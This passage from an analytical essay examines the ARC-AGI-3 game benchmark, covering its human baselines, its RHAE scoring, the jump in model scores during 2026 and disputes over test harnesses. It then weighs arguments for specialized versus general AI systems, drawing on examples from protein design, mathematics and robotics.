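The designers also tried to make every game different. They checked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. They rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were more lenient with the tutorials.

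Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its yearly competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so practicing on the public games should help less.

### The human players

The foundation invited 486 people, not selected for any special skill, to a test centre in San Francisco to try out 414 candidate games. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game the player finished. Players had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes, though they could restart the level they were on. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

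When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people tried and finished each public game. All ten players finished the easiest one, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. Across all the public games, which are the easier ones, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

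### From moves to a score

The score is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). For each level that the AI finishes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the AI made and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who finished that level by how few moves they used and takes the one in the middle. If five people finished, the baseline is the third. If four finished, it is also the third.

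| AI's moves when the baseline is 10 | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Without the squaring, an AI that needed twice as many moves as people would get half marks, which the foundation considers too generous. Official runs end after five times the human number of moves, so the last row of the table is only an illustration. An AI that finishes a level in an official run gets at least 4% for it.

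Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, so in a six-level game the last level makes up 6/21 of the score and the first, a tutorial, only 1/21. An AI's score for a game can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight, so an AI that completes only the first four of six levels can get at most 10/21, or about 48%. The overall score is the average over all games.

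Until April 2026, the baseline was stricter: it was the second-best player on each level. The foundation changed it because luck had too much influence. On at least one level, a blind early choice could rule out the shortest solution. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 moves. An AI that takes 30 moves would have scored 64% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. In practice, this change and a change to the maximum score for a level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

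That maximum is now 115% instead of 100%, so that a player who does very well on most levels can make up for a poor result on one. But the foundation's documents apply it differently. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score to 115%. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* report limits the ratio h / a to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of about 132%.

If an AI gets the maximum score on the first five levels of a six-level game, a 115% limit lets it use about 26% more moves than people on the last level and still score 100% for the game. A 132% limit lets it use more than twice as many moves as people on that level. Under either limit, an AI can get a perfect score without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize describes a perfect score as meaning that it did.

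RHAE also combines the moves a player spends learning a game with the moves that any solution needs. Suppose that someone who already knew the rules would need 50 moves for a level, while first-time players take 60 and an AI takes 70. The AI spent 20 moves on learning and people spent 10, but the AI scores 73%. On a short level where the three numbers are 5, 15 and 25, the AI and people spent the same 20 and 10 moves on learning, but the AI scores only 36%. The foundation estimates the shortest solution to each level, so it could report the learning moves separately.

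### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the test came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. An AI would score about 0.5% if it finished the tutorial at human speed in six of the 55 semi-private games and did nothing else (assuming six levels per game). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two newer models also scored no higher than 0.50% that spring, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

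Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new record of 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra got two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

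| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

For the last three models, the higher scores are from ARC Prize's results page, which does not name the harness. The lower scores are from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal lists the lower scores as the Standard results, so the higher ones presumably come from the Provider Adapter.

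With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so beating it is a stronger result than beating the median person. On the last level of the hard game that only two people finished, the baseline is the higher of their two move counts.

ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to never work out how a game functions or to work it out and then usually need about as many moves as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, which is still true of programs that try moves more or less at random. If that pattern holds, the low scores in spring came mostly from games that the models never worked out, and less from slow learning.

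A model can do well on the older puzzles and still score poorly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap fits the foundation's suspicion that developers can train for the puzzles, though it could also mean that finding things out by acting is a separate ability that smaller models still lack.

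### What a model remembers between moves

OpenAI objected to the common setup before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders found two causes for GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 pictures at most.

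Bigio and Sanders then kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. They argue that this test is fairer because OpenAI trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in its products. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%, so Sol was still behind.

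The foundation had defended a minimal common setup since the launch. It wants to measure the model's intelligence, and a clever harness contains some of its engineers' intelligence. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a harness that Duke University researchers developed on three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation also argues that a future AGI should not need task-specific help, and that a shared interface makes models from different companies comparable.

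The two sides soon came closer to agreeing. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score for new models.

OpenAI has the better argument for comparing AI with people, because human players remember what they were thinking one move ago. A person who forgot every plan after each key press and had only a few written notes would probably do badly too. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models with one another, but it partly tests how well they write notes to themselves. It also may not have been entirely neutral, since The Decoder mentions a dispute over whether it used an old OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface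 already had.

Astra's results also suggest that memory mattered more than the amount of thinking. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", but only 62.7%, at a higher cost, with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. In the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because without private reasoning the model does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

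Much of the news coverage ignored these differences. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The claim that Sol had overtaken Opus 5 compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If that ratio also held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private set.

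Harnesses made for the benchmark can raise scores further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised Sol's score on the public games to 95.35% without changing the model. But when a game scored below 80, they reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result, whereas the human players had a single attempt. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other systems at 99% or more on the public set, one of them for only $400.

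Such scores are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar games, because the engineers could study the public set for as long as they liked. The foundation released its own harness that scores 100% on the public set just by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize also reports that a prizewinner in the competition's first round found that results on public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

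### What a count of moves leaves out

RHAE counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can compute for an hour before making a move, or simulate thousands of moves internally, without changing its score. This makes sense where actions are expensive, but it is less useful to someone who has to pay for the computation.

Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. People cost the foundation about $12.78 per game they tried. If they finish 42% of games, as they did in the public set, that comes to about $35 per finished game, including the bonus. By this rough estimate, Astra learned the games in half as many moves as people but cost ten times as much. People probably finish fewer of the harder semi-private games, which would narrow the cost gap. ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the electricity a brain would use, which it puts at 0.067 cents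 per game. This comparison is unfair because the price of running a model also covers hardware and staff.

The score also doesn't account for earlier training. The foundation tries to discount models that developers have prepared for the test, but it can't inspect their training data. A company could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them, as the foundation suspects happened with the puzzles. Astra's record doesn't show whether it was trained this way. The hidden games are harder to prepare for because they differ from the public ones. Models from three companies passed 97% within about ten weeks, which could reflect a general advance or three companies focusing on the same benchmark.

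This kind of preparation would matter to Goldfeder and colleagues only if it failed to carry over to other tasks. It matters more for Chollet's measure, which accounts for prior knowledge.

RHAE is also limited because it scores each game separately. Later levels within a game test whether the player can reuse a rule in a new combination, but the score doesn't measure whether a system plays its fiftieth game better than its first, or whether it could still play the first one a week later. A tester could measure improvement across games by giving a system the same games in several random orders, letting it keep its notes, and comparing its results on the same game when it came early and when it came late.

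The test also can't show how far a system exceeds people. An AI that finishes a level in half the baseline number of moves would score 400% on it without a cap, but the test caps level scores at 115% and the overall score at 100%. These caps were reasonable when every model scored under 1%. Now that several are close to the maximum, the caps hide most of the difference between a system slightly better than people and one far better, which is the difference that matters for a superhuman goal.

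Finally, the games are designed to have no practical use, while SAI is about tasks that matter, including physical ones. Most of those tasks are messier than a game on a grid. The foundation acknowledges that its games have fixed mechanics and clear goals. In a lab, by contrast, a spectrometer drifts, samples vary, and a chemist may change her mind about what to measure. Astra's result is good evidence that an AI can learn an unfamiliar system of rules from less experience than people need. It is much weaker evidence about learning to use a spectrometer, and hardly any evidence about learning physical tasks such as folding laundry.

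### The competition and ARC-AGI-4

The yearly competition tests much smaller systems, because entries must run on limited hardware without internet access and so can't use the largest commercial models. A preview contest in summer 2025 used three hidden games, and the winner, from the company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. Its small neural network learned to predict which moves would change the picture, then explored in the hope of winning by chance. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs also won the 2026 contest, with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

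Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran an open model with 176 billion weights for nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agent tested guesses about each game with short runs of moves and saved what it learned in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any one of them. The result shows that learning these games at close to human efficiency no longer takes the largest models or thousands of dollars. Because the system was built for the benchmark, its score does not show that the open model would learn other kinds of task equally well.

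The foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived, and it repeated this after Astra's result. For its next benchmark, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should come out in early 2027 and will test whether a system can create new ideas instead of only applying known ones. That will be harder to score against people, because few people invent anything important in a 90-minute session, whereas the designers of ARC-AGI-3 could count on at least two of ten members of the public to finish each game.

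## Do specialized systems beat general ones?

General-purpose models hold the highest scores on ARC-AGI-3, but in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues advise researchers to stop pursuing generality and build specialized systems. They cite a theorem about learning, an argument about limited resources, the tendency of tasks to interfere with one another, and the success of AlphaFold.

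### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner has studied some labelled examples and now has to label two new ones yes or no. The true labels have four possible combinations. The table shows how many labels two different guesses get right in each case.

| True labels | Guess "yes, yes" | Guess "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
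| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two possible guesses are mirror images of these, so they also average one right out of two. Any guess for a label is right in exactly half of the cases, so with n new labels the learner averages n/2 right across the 2^n cases. The examples it has already studied make no difference, because all the cases fit them equally well.

David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. Every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right on average over all yes-or-no classification problems, when each problem counts equally, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a related 1997 theorem about search by Wolpert and William Macready. Under that theorem, any two search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well after the same number of tries, averaged over all possible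 problems on a finite set of options.

Another theorem with the same name is that for every learner, there is some task that it will probably do badly and another learner will do perfectly. This version is closer to Goldfeder and colleagues' paraphrase, that no algorithm "works best for every problem". But the result is weak, because the other learner could be a program that ignores its training and always gives the right answers to that one task.

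### From the theorem to specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues correctly infer that a learner can beat chance only by making assumptions about the problems it will meet. They then argue that specialists win because an algorithm does well by fitting its target problem. But under the theorem, specialists have no advantage. Even the learning method behind AlphaFold gets 50% when averaged over all possible labellings. Specialists and generalists alike beat 50% only because of which problems actually come up.

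Suppose that in practice neighbouring labels agree nine times out of ten. A learner that sees one label and copies it to the neighbour will be right 90% of the time. Copying relies on the assumption that neighbours tend to be alike, which applies to subjects as different as temperatures on successive days and neighbouring points in a photograph. The case for specialists depends on how many subjects can share an assumption, which the theorem doesn't settle.

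Goldblum and colleagues argue that one general learner can do well on a great many real problems. They measure how regular data are by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which Legg and Hutter also use to weight environments. Almost all possible datasets are too irregular to be produced by a program much shorter than the data. For a random string of bits, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is at most about 1 in 524,000. Real datasets compress far better than this, so real problems are unusually regular.

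Neural networks also seem biased toward regular patterns, even in data they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image, and trained a type of network designed for photographs. The network predicted the labels well, even though the images had none of the spatial structure that such networks are designed to use. They also gave GPT-3, an early language model, number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for that sequence got longer. Even untrained language models with random weights produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

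Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how much data a program would need to choose among specialists automatically. If it tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best, they put the gap between that model's score on those examples and its true accuracy at less than 3.4 percentage points, with more than 99% probability. (Their formula gives about 2.4.) Picking the right model for a subject therefore takes thousands of examples rather than billions. That is still too many for a laboratory with six samples, and they accept that trying so many models is impractical.

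This work is a good reply to the argument from the theorem but weaker evidence for generalists, because a vision network that does well on tables may still do worse than a method designed for tables. Goldblum and colleagues also concede that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot carry out many simple algorithms, because they do a limited amount of computation on each input.

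The theorem is also about learning methods, whereas the slogan about proteins and laundry is about finished systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one fairly general learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate, specialized network for each game. Even if one learning method suited every useful task, training a different model for each might still be best.

If the theorem ruled out general systems, it would also rule out general fast learners. Averaged over all possible labellings, a learner is right about new examples half the time whether it has trained on ten examples or ten million, so more training never brings it closer to an 80% target. SAI avoids this problem only by restricting the tasks, as human-centred definitions of AGI also do.

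### Dividing a finite budget

The paper's second argument is that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each falls to zero. This assumes that the tasks get equal shares and have nothing in common. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and learning each from scratch takes 10 units of computation, 8 of which are spent on skills all the tasks need, such as recognizing objects. Learning the tasks separately takes 1,000 units. A system that learns the shared skills once needs only 8 + 100 × 2 = 208 units, which would be enough to train only 20 separate specialists.

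Even with sharing, 2 units per task would add up to an infinite amount for a system that has to learn infinitely many tasks. But some infinite sets of tasks need no extra effort per task. For example, a child who learns long addition can add any of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers. So the argument depends on whether each sum counts as a new task or all of them count as one.

The comparison also depends on how the computation is divided. If a protein specialist gets all 208 units and a generalist divides 208 units among 100 tasks, the specialist should do better at proteins. It could even study the other 99 subjects if that helped. But giving the specialist all 208 units leaves none for the other 99 tasks. For a company that needs all 100, the fair comparison is between one system with all the computation and 100 specialists with about 2 units each.

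Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that because planning is hard, a specialist can do better by handling only some environments and goals. A planning problem can be described as a list of true-or-false facts, actions that change them, and a goal. With 30 facts there are about a billion possible situations, and with 100 there are about 10^30. In the worst case, every known method takes an exponential amount of work.

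Specialized systems often do beat general ones, but a narrow subject isn't necessarily an easy one. Planning delivery routes, for example, is very hard in the worst case, even for a program that does nothing else. A general planner could also recognize an easy kind of problem and switch to a fast method for it. The paper itself notes that hard worst cases do not make planning impossible in practice.

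### When tasks help and when they interfere

Learning one task can make a system better at another (positive transfer) or worse (negative transfer). Goldfeder and colleagues accept that both happen, and they attribute negative transfer to tasks competing for capacity in the network and requiring different changes to its weights. For example, if raising a certain weight reduces errors on spectra but lowering it reduces errors on grant applications, training on both may leave it at a value that suits neither.

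A calculation shows when sharing should help. Suppose a laboratory has two spectrometers, and each reads too high by some fixed amount. To estimate these errors, the laboratory measures a known sample n times on each instrument, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 unit. It can estimate each error separately or pool all the measurements into one estimate for both instruments.

Pooling halves the variance from noise, from 1/n to 1/(2n). But if the true errors differ by d, the pooled estimate is off by d/2 for each instrument, which adds d²/4 to the mean squared error. Pooling is therefore better only when d is less than √(2/n), which is about 0.45 units with 10 measurements per instrument and 0.045 with 1,000.

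So sharing helps most when each task has few examples, and it can do harm when each has plenty. This is awkward for the SAI proposal, because fast learning means doing well with few examples, which is where breadth is most useful. Specialists should instead have their advantage in the best performance possible after long practice. The calculation exaggerates the conflict, since the laboratory could also start from the pooled estimate and adjust it for each instrument as measurements come in. Neural networks can do something similar by learning general features first and then adjusting to a particular task.

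### Mixtures of experts

Goldfeder and colleagues see support for specialization in general models that use a mixture-of-experts design, which they call "a technological acknowledgment" that one set of weights cannot serve every input well. In these models, some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores each expert for every token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two, the token passes through 1/32 of the experts' weights.

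A simpler reason engineers also use a mixture of experts is that it lets a model have many more weights without needing more computation for each token. The name is somewhat misleading, because nobody assigns the experts to subjects. The router and the experts are trained together, and they end up dividing the work in whatever way reduced errors during training.

That division often has little to do with subjects. *Mixtral of Experts*, published by the French company Mistral AI in 2024, reported no obvious pattern in which experts handled which topics. Papers in biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The routing followed grammar and formatting more closely. The indentation in computer code, for example, tended to go to the same experts. Another open model, OLMoE, showed clearer specialization by subject that same year, so how experts divide the work seems to vary between models.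 In either case, the experts in such a model share its other layers and learn from the same training data, which makes them much less separate than AlphaFold and a laundry robot.

Routing also matters because the paper makes an exception for it. The paper predicts that a system that handles both protein folding and laundry folding will fall short of a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for instance through routing or submodels. This makes the claim very hard to refute, because if a generalist does match the specialist, one can say that it must have specialized internally. A fair test needs some independent sign of internal specialization. Researchers could, for example, disable the parts of the network that are most active during laundry folding and check whether its protein predictions get worse.

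### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. This seems to count against specialized systems. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but distinguish knowledge of a subject from focus on it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but that system will still benefit from working on proteins alone.

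The distinction is sound, and newer protein models fit it well. The research institute Biohub (2026) trained a language model called ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, hoping it would learn the rules of protein biology from the data. ESMC uses relatively little human theory about folding, but its subject is very narrow. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) introduces a tool that also uses transformers, in this case to design new proteins. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers have replaced specialized kinds of program in many jobs. But ESMC and RFdiffusion3 are still separate, specialized models, even though they share a type of network.

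Growing computing power weakens part of the case for specialized systems because it makes larger general systems possible. Extra size should narrow the gap if generalists lose because they have too little capacity for every task. But it may not close a gap caused by differences in training data until the generalist is trained on the same data as the specialists.

### Proteins

AlphaFold is the paper's main evidence, and specialized systems have continued to improve on it. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same parent as DeepMind, announced that its new system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together in cases unlike those in the training data.

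Combinations of specialists do better still. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including the one for single proteins, in the latest round of the leading protein structure prediction contest, held every two years since 1994. Their system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best candidate structure. This is close to Goldfeder and colleagues' recommendation to build the strongest specialists and combine them where necessary.

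DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in July 2026. According to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, the system had largely accomplished the task its designers had set, and outside researchers were already carrying the work forward. DeepTech深科技's *AlphaFold团队散场背后，是蛋白质AI发展的停滞* (2026) describes the breakup as a sign that protein AI had stagnated, but the results of November 2026 make that doubtful. Most of the researchers had moved to other projects, including genomics, nuclear fusion and DeepMind's general model, Gemini. AlphaFold could not switch to fusion as its researchers did, which shows that a specialist's success has little to do with adaptability.

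General-purpose models entered the field in earnest in 2026. On 24 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that the company's general models had designed by reasoning and writing code. The main task was to design small proteins that bind to a given target, as many drugs do. Unlike AlphaFold's task, this one starts with a function and requires finding a protein that performs it.

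凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional protein shapes, but specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. In a second experiment, the OpenAI models rewrote the sequences of existing antibody parts, and about two-thirds still bound to their targets.

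In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic had two of its general Claude models run entire protein design projects using open-source specialist programs. Claude researched each target, decided where on it a protein should bind, installed the programs, and ranked the resulting designs. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs.

| Designer | Part that specialists played | Designs that bound |
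|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, in its original paper (2023) | RFdiffusion is itself a specialist | 19% |
| GPT-6.2 | Wrote the sequences and chose the candidates | 10.9% (35 of 322) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Generated and scored the designs under Claude's direction | 27% (354 of 1,320) |

These percentages are only loosely comparable, because the targets were mostly different and success depends heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing them. OpenAI gives the same caution about the gap between its result and RFdiffusion's. In a comparison done entirely by computer, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, while a newer internal OpenAI model scored 43.7% to RFdiffusion's 27.8%. But RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and RFdiffusion3 would be a harder comparison. OpenAI's models were still behind specialized models at predicting complete protein structures.

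Claude's result was the best of the three, but it is hard to count as a win for general systems. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude did not learn protein physics, and that the innovation was coordinating tools that protein designers already use every day. Scoring the designs also depended on combining specialized programs. In a test on earlier data, three prediction programs combined separated good designs from bad ones better than any of the three alone, and better than AlphaFold 3.

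However, coordination helped a lot. For one target, a protein called RBX1, a recent open competition had produced 245 designs, of which 9 (about 4%) bound to the target. Claude produced 90 designs, of which 28 (31%) bound, and its best design bound more tightly than the competition's winner.

The Anthropic study also includes a rough test of the finite-energy argument. When Mythos Preview worked on 14 targets at once, 26.7% of its designs bound, compared with 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. However, the single-target projects also had more money and time per target. Each had $10,000 for computing and 24 hours, while the combined project had $50,000 in total, or about $3,600 per target, and 48 hours for all 14. These figures therefore don't show whether concentrating on one target would help if the money and time per target were the same.

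Tetra-1, a model from the startup SimpleX, may be the best challenge to the division between specialists and generalists because it belongs to both groups. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质* (2026) describes how it alternates between reasoning in words and generating protein structures within a single chain of thought. A general model such as Claude has to send a protein to an outside program and read the answer as text, which loses much of the atomic detail. Tetra-1 outperformed AlphaFold 3, Isomorphic's new system and Claude Opus 5.5 on proteins without known relatives and on complicated interfaces between molecules. If this result holds more widely, knowledge from text can help with protein structures, and a broader system can beat a specialist at its own task.

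### Mathematics and robots

In mathematics, general models quickly overtook specialized ones. In 2024, DeepMind tested two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved four of the six problems, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems from the ordinary text, within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had given its model some extra training in mathematics, so it was not purely general.

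General systems have kept their lead over specialized ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the same model that fills in forms and updates customer records, achieved the highest scores yet on a range of mathematics and science tests. Claude, which Alpöge used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is also a general model.

One likely reason for the difference is that mathematicians write their work in words and symbols, so a language model's ordinary training already includes much of it. Mathematical reasoning also has much in common with programming. A protein's shape is recorded as a list of coordinates for thousands of atoms, and little in ordinary text resembles that. If this explanation is right, specialized systems should keep their advantage longest where the data look least like a general system's training data.

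The other half of the slogan concerns robotics. A robot's policy is the program that turns sensor readings into movements. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compared policies trained on a single task with policies trained first on many tasks and then on the one in question. The evaluators did not know which policy was running. The policies with broad training succeeded more often, coped better with changed conditions, and learned new tasks from a fraction of the data.

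A robot has even folded laundry this way. In 2024 the startup Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on many tasks and several kinds of robot, and then trained it further on laundry. So the best way to build a laundry specialist may be to start from a general robot model. (Whether such a model should also predict the results of its movements is a separate question, about world models.)

None of this shows that studying proteins makes a robot better at folding shirts, and Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that one system would gain nothing from doing both. But they chose two tasks with little in common. Most jobs that a laboratory or household needs are more closely related, such as operating two kinds of spectrometer, or folding shirts and making beds. Getahun's objection still applies even to proteins and laundry, because a single system that came second at both might be the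 better choice if it cost much less than two specialists.

### General systems that produce specialists

The Toyota result suggests combining the two approaches by training one system broadly, then turning copies of it into specialists as needed. AI companies already do this. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a small relative of its general model GPT-4o that it had specialized for protein engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialized model for biology and drug discovery, which the company sells alongside its general ones. A company would have little reason to sell specialized models if it expected its general model to be best at everything. A general system can also use specialized systems that other people made, as Claude did with the protein programs.

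This would give people who favour AGI a broad system at the centre, and give Goldfeder and colleagues a specialist for each job. It also comes close to the definition of SAI, which concerns what a system can learn. But the two sides would still disagree about who should coordinate the specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to design how the specialists work together, at least in medicine, science and other high-stakes fields, while an AGI supporter would want the general system to work that out for itself.

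Anthropic's experiment falls between the two. Claude chose the programs and managed the work without help on any design decision, but it followed a prompt of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third of the prompt explained the science and the tools. The rest was instructions for delegating, checking results and pacing its spending, which the researchers had revised over a series of trial runs. The 24 hours Claude spent on a target exclude that preparation, so they would overstate how quickly it learned to design proteins.

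Even a system that could produce specialists by itself would have to decide when one was worth producing. Suppose specializing a copy for a task costs $5,000, and the specialist then saves 2 cents per use. It pays for itself after 250,000 uses. Biologists have looked up far more protein shapes than that, so a dedicated system makes sense for them. A chemist who wants to run an unfamiliar spectrometer for one afternoon is better off with a generalist that learns quickly, even if a specialist would eventually take better readings.

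## Self-supervised learning and world models

A system that can specialize in any job needs a way to learn each job quickly. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues write that SAI "doesn't dictate a specific architecture", but they recommend self-supervised learning and world models.

1. To learn a task from few examples, a system needs a strong prior.
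2. Labelled data are too scarce to supply that prior for a wide range of tasks, so the system should learn from unlabelled data.
3. To do a new task with little or no practice, a system has to plan. Planning requires predicting what actions will do, so the system needs a world model.
4. The world model should predict compact representations of a situation instead of words or pixels.
5. Autoregressive models, which produce their output piece by piece, are a poor basis for long tasks because their errors pile up.

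The first step follows from the same reasoning as the no-free-lunch theorem. Many rules fit a few examples, and only prior knowledge gives a reason to prefer one of them.

The second step mostly follows, although unlabelled data are not the only substitute for labels. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself. But the step gives no reason to prefer LeCun's designs to language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text. The paper credits self-supervised learning with the rise of GPT models.

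The third step is plausible, but systems can adapt in other ways. A robot policy can turn camera images directly into movements without predicting what those movements will do, and the Toyota policies learned new tasks from a fraction of the usual data.

The last two steps are bets about which kind of prediction works best, and they fit poorly with SAI's neutrality about architecture. If a language model learned important tasks faster than anything else, it would rank first on SAI's metric.

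### Learning from hidden parts

An infrared spectrum shows how strongly a sample absorbs light at each frequency. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 spectra, but a chemist has identified only 50 of the samples. Self-supervised learning can use all 100,000 spectra by hiding part of each one, such as the region around 1,700 cm⁻¹, and training a network to fill it in from the rest.

Carboxylic acids absorb strongly near 1,700 and have a very broad band between about 2,500 and 3,300. The network can therefore reduce its errors by learning that the broad band usually comes with a strong peak near 1,700. It ends up with something close to the concept of an acid, without labels showing which samples are acids. The chemist's 50 labels may then be enough to teach it the names of several groups of chemicals, though they would be far too few to teach a network to read spectra from scratch.

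Language models learn in a similar way, except that the hidden part is always the next token.

The method works only if the data contain patterns that matter for the later task. If the laboratory deleted every bad reading from its archive, the network could not learn what a spectrum looks like when the lamp is failing.

### Predicting representations

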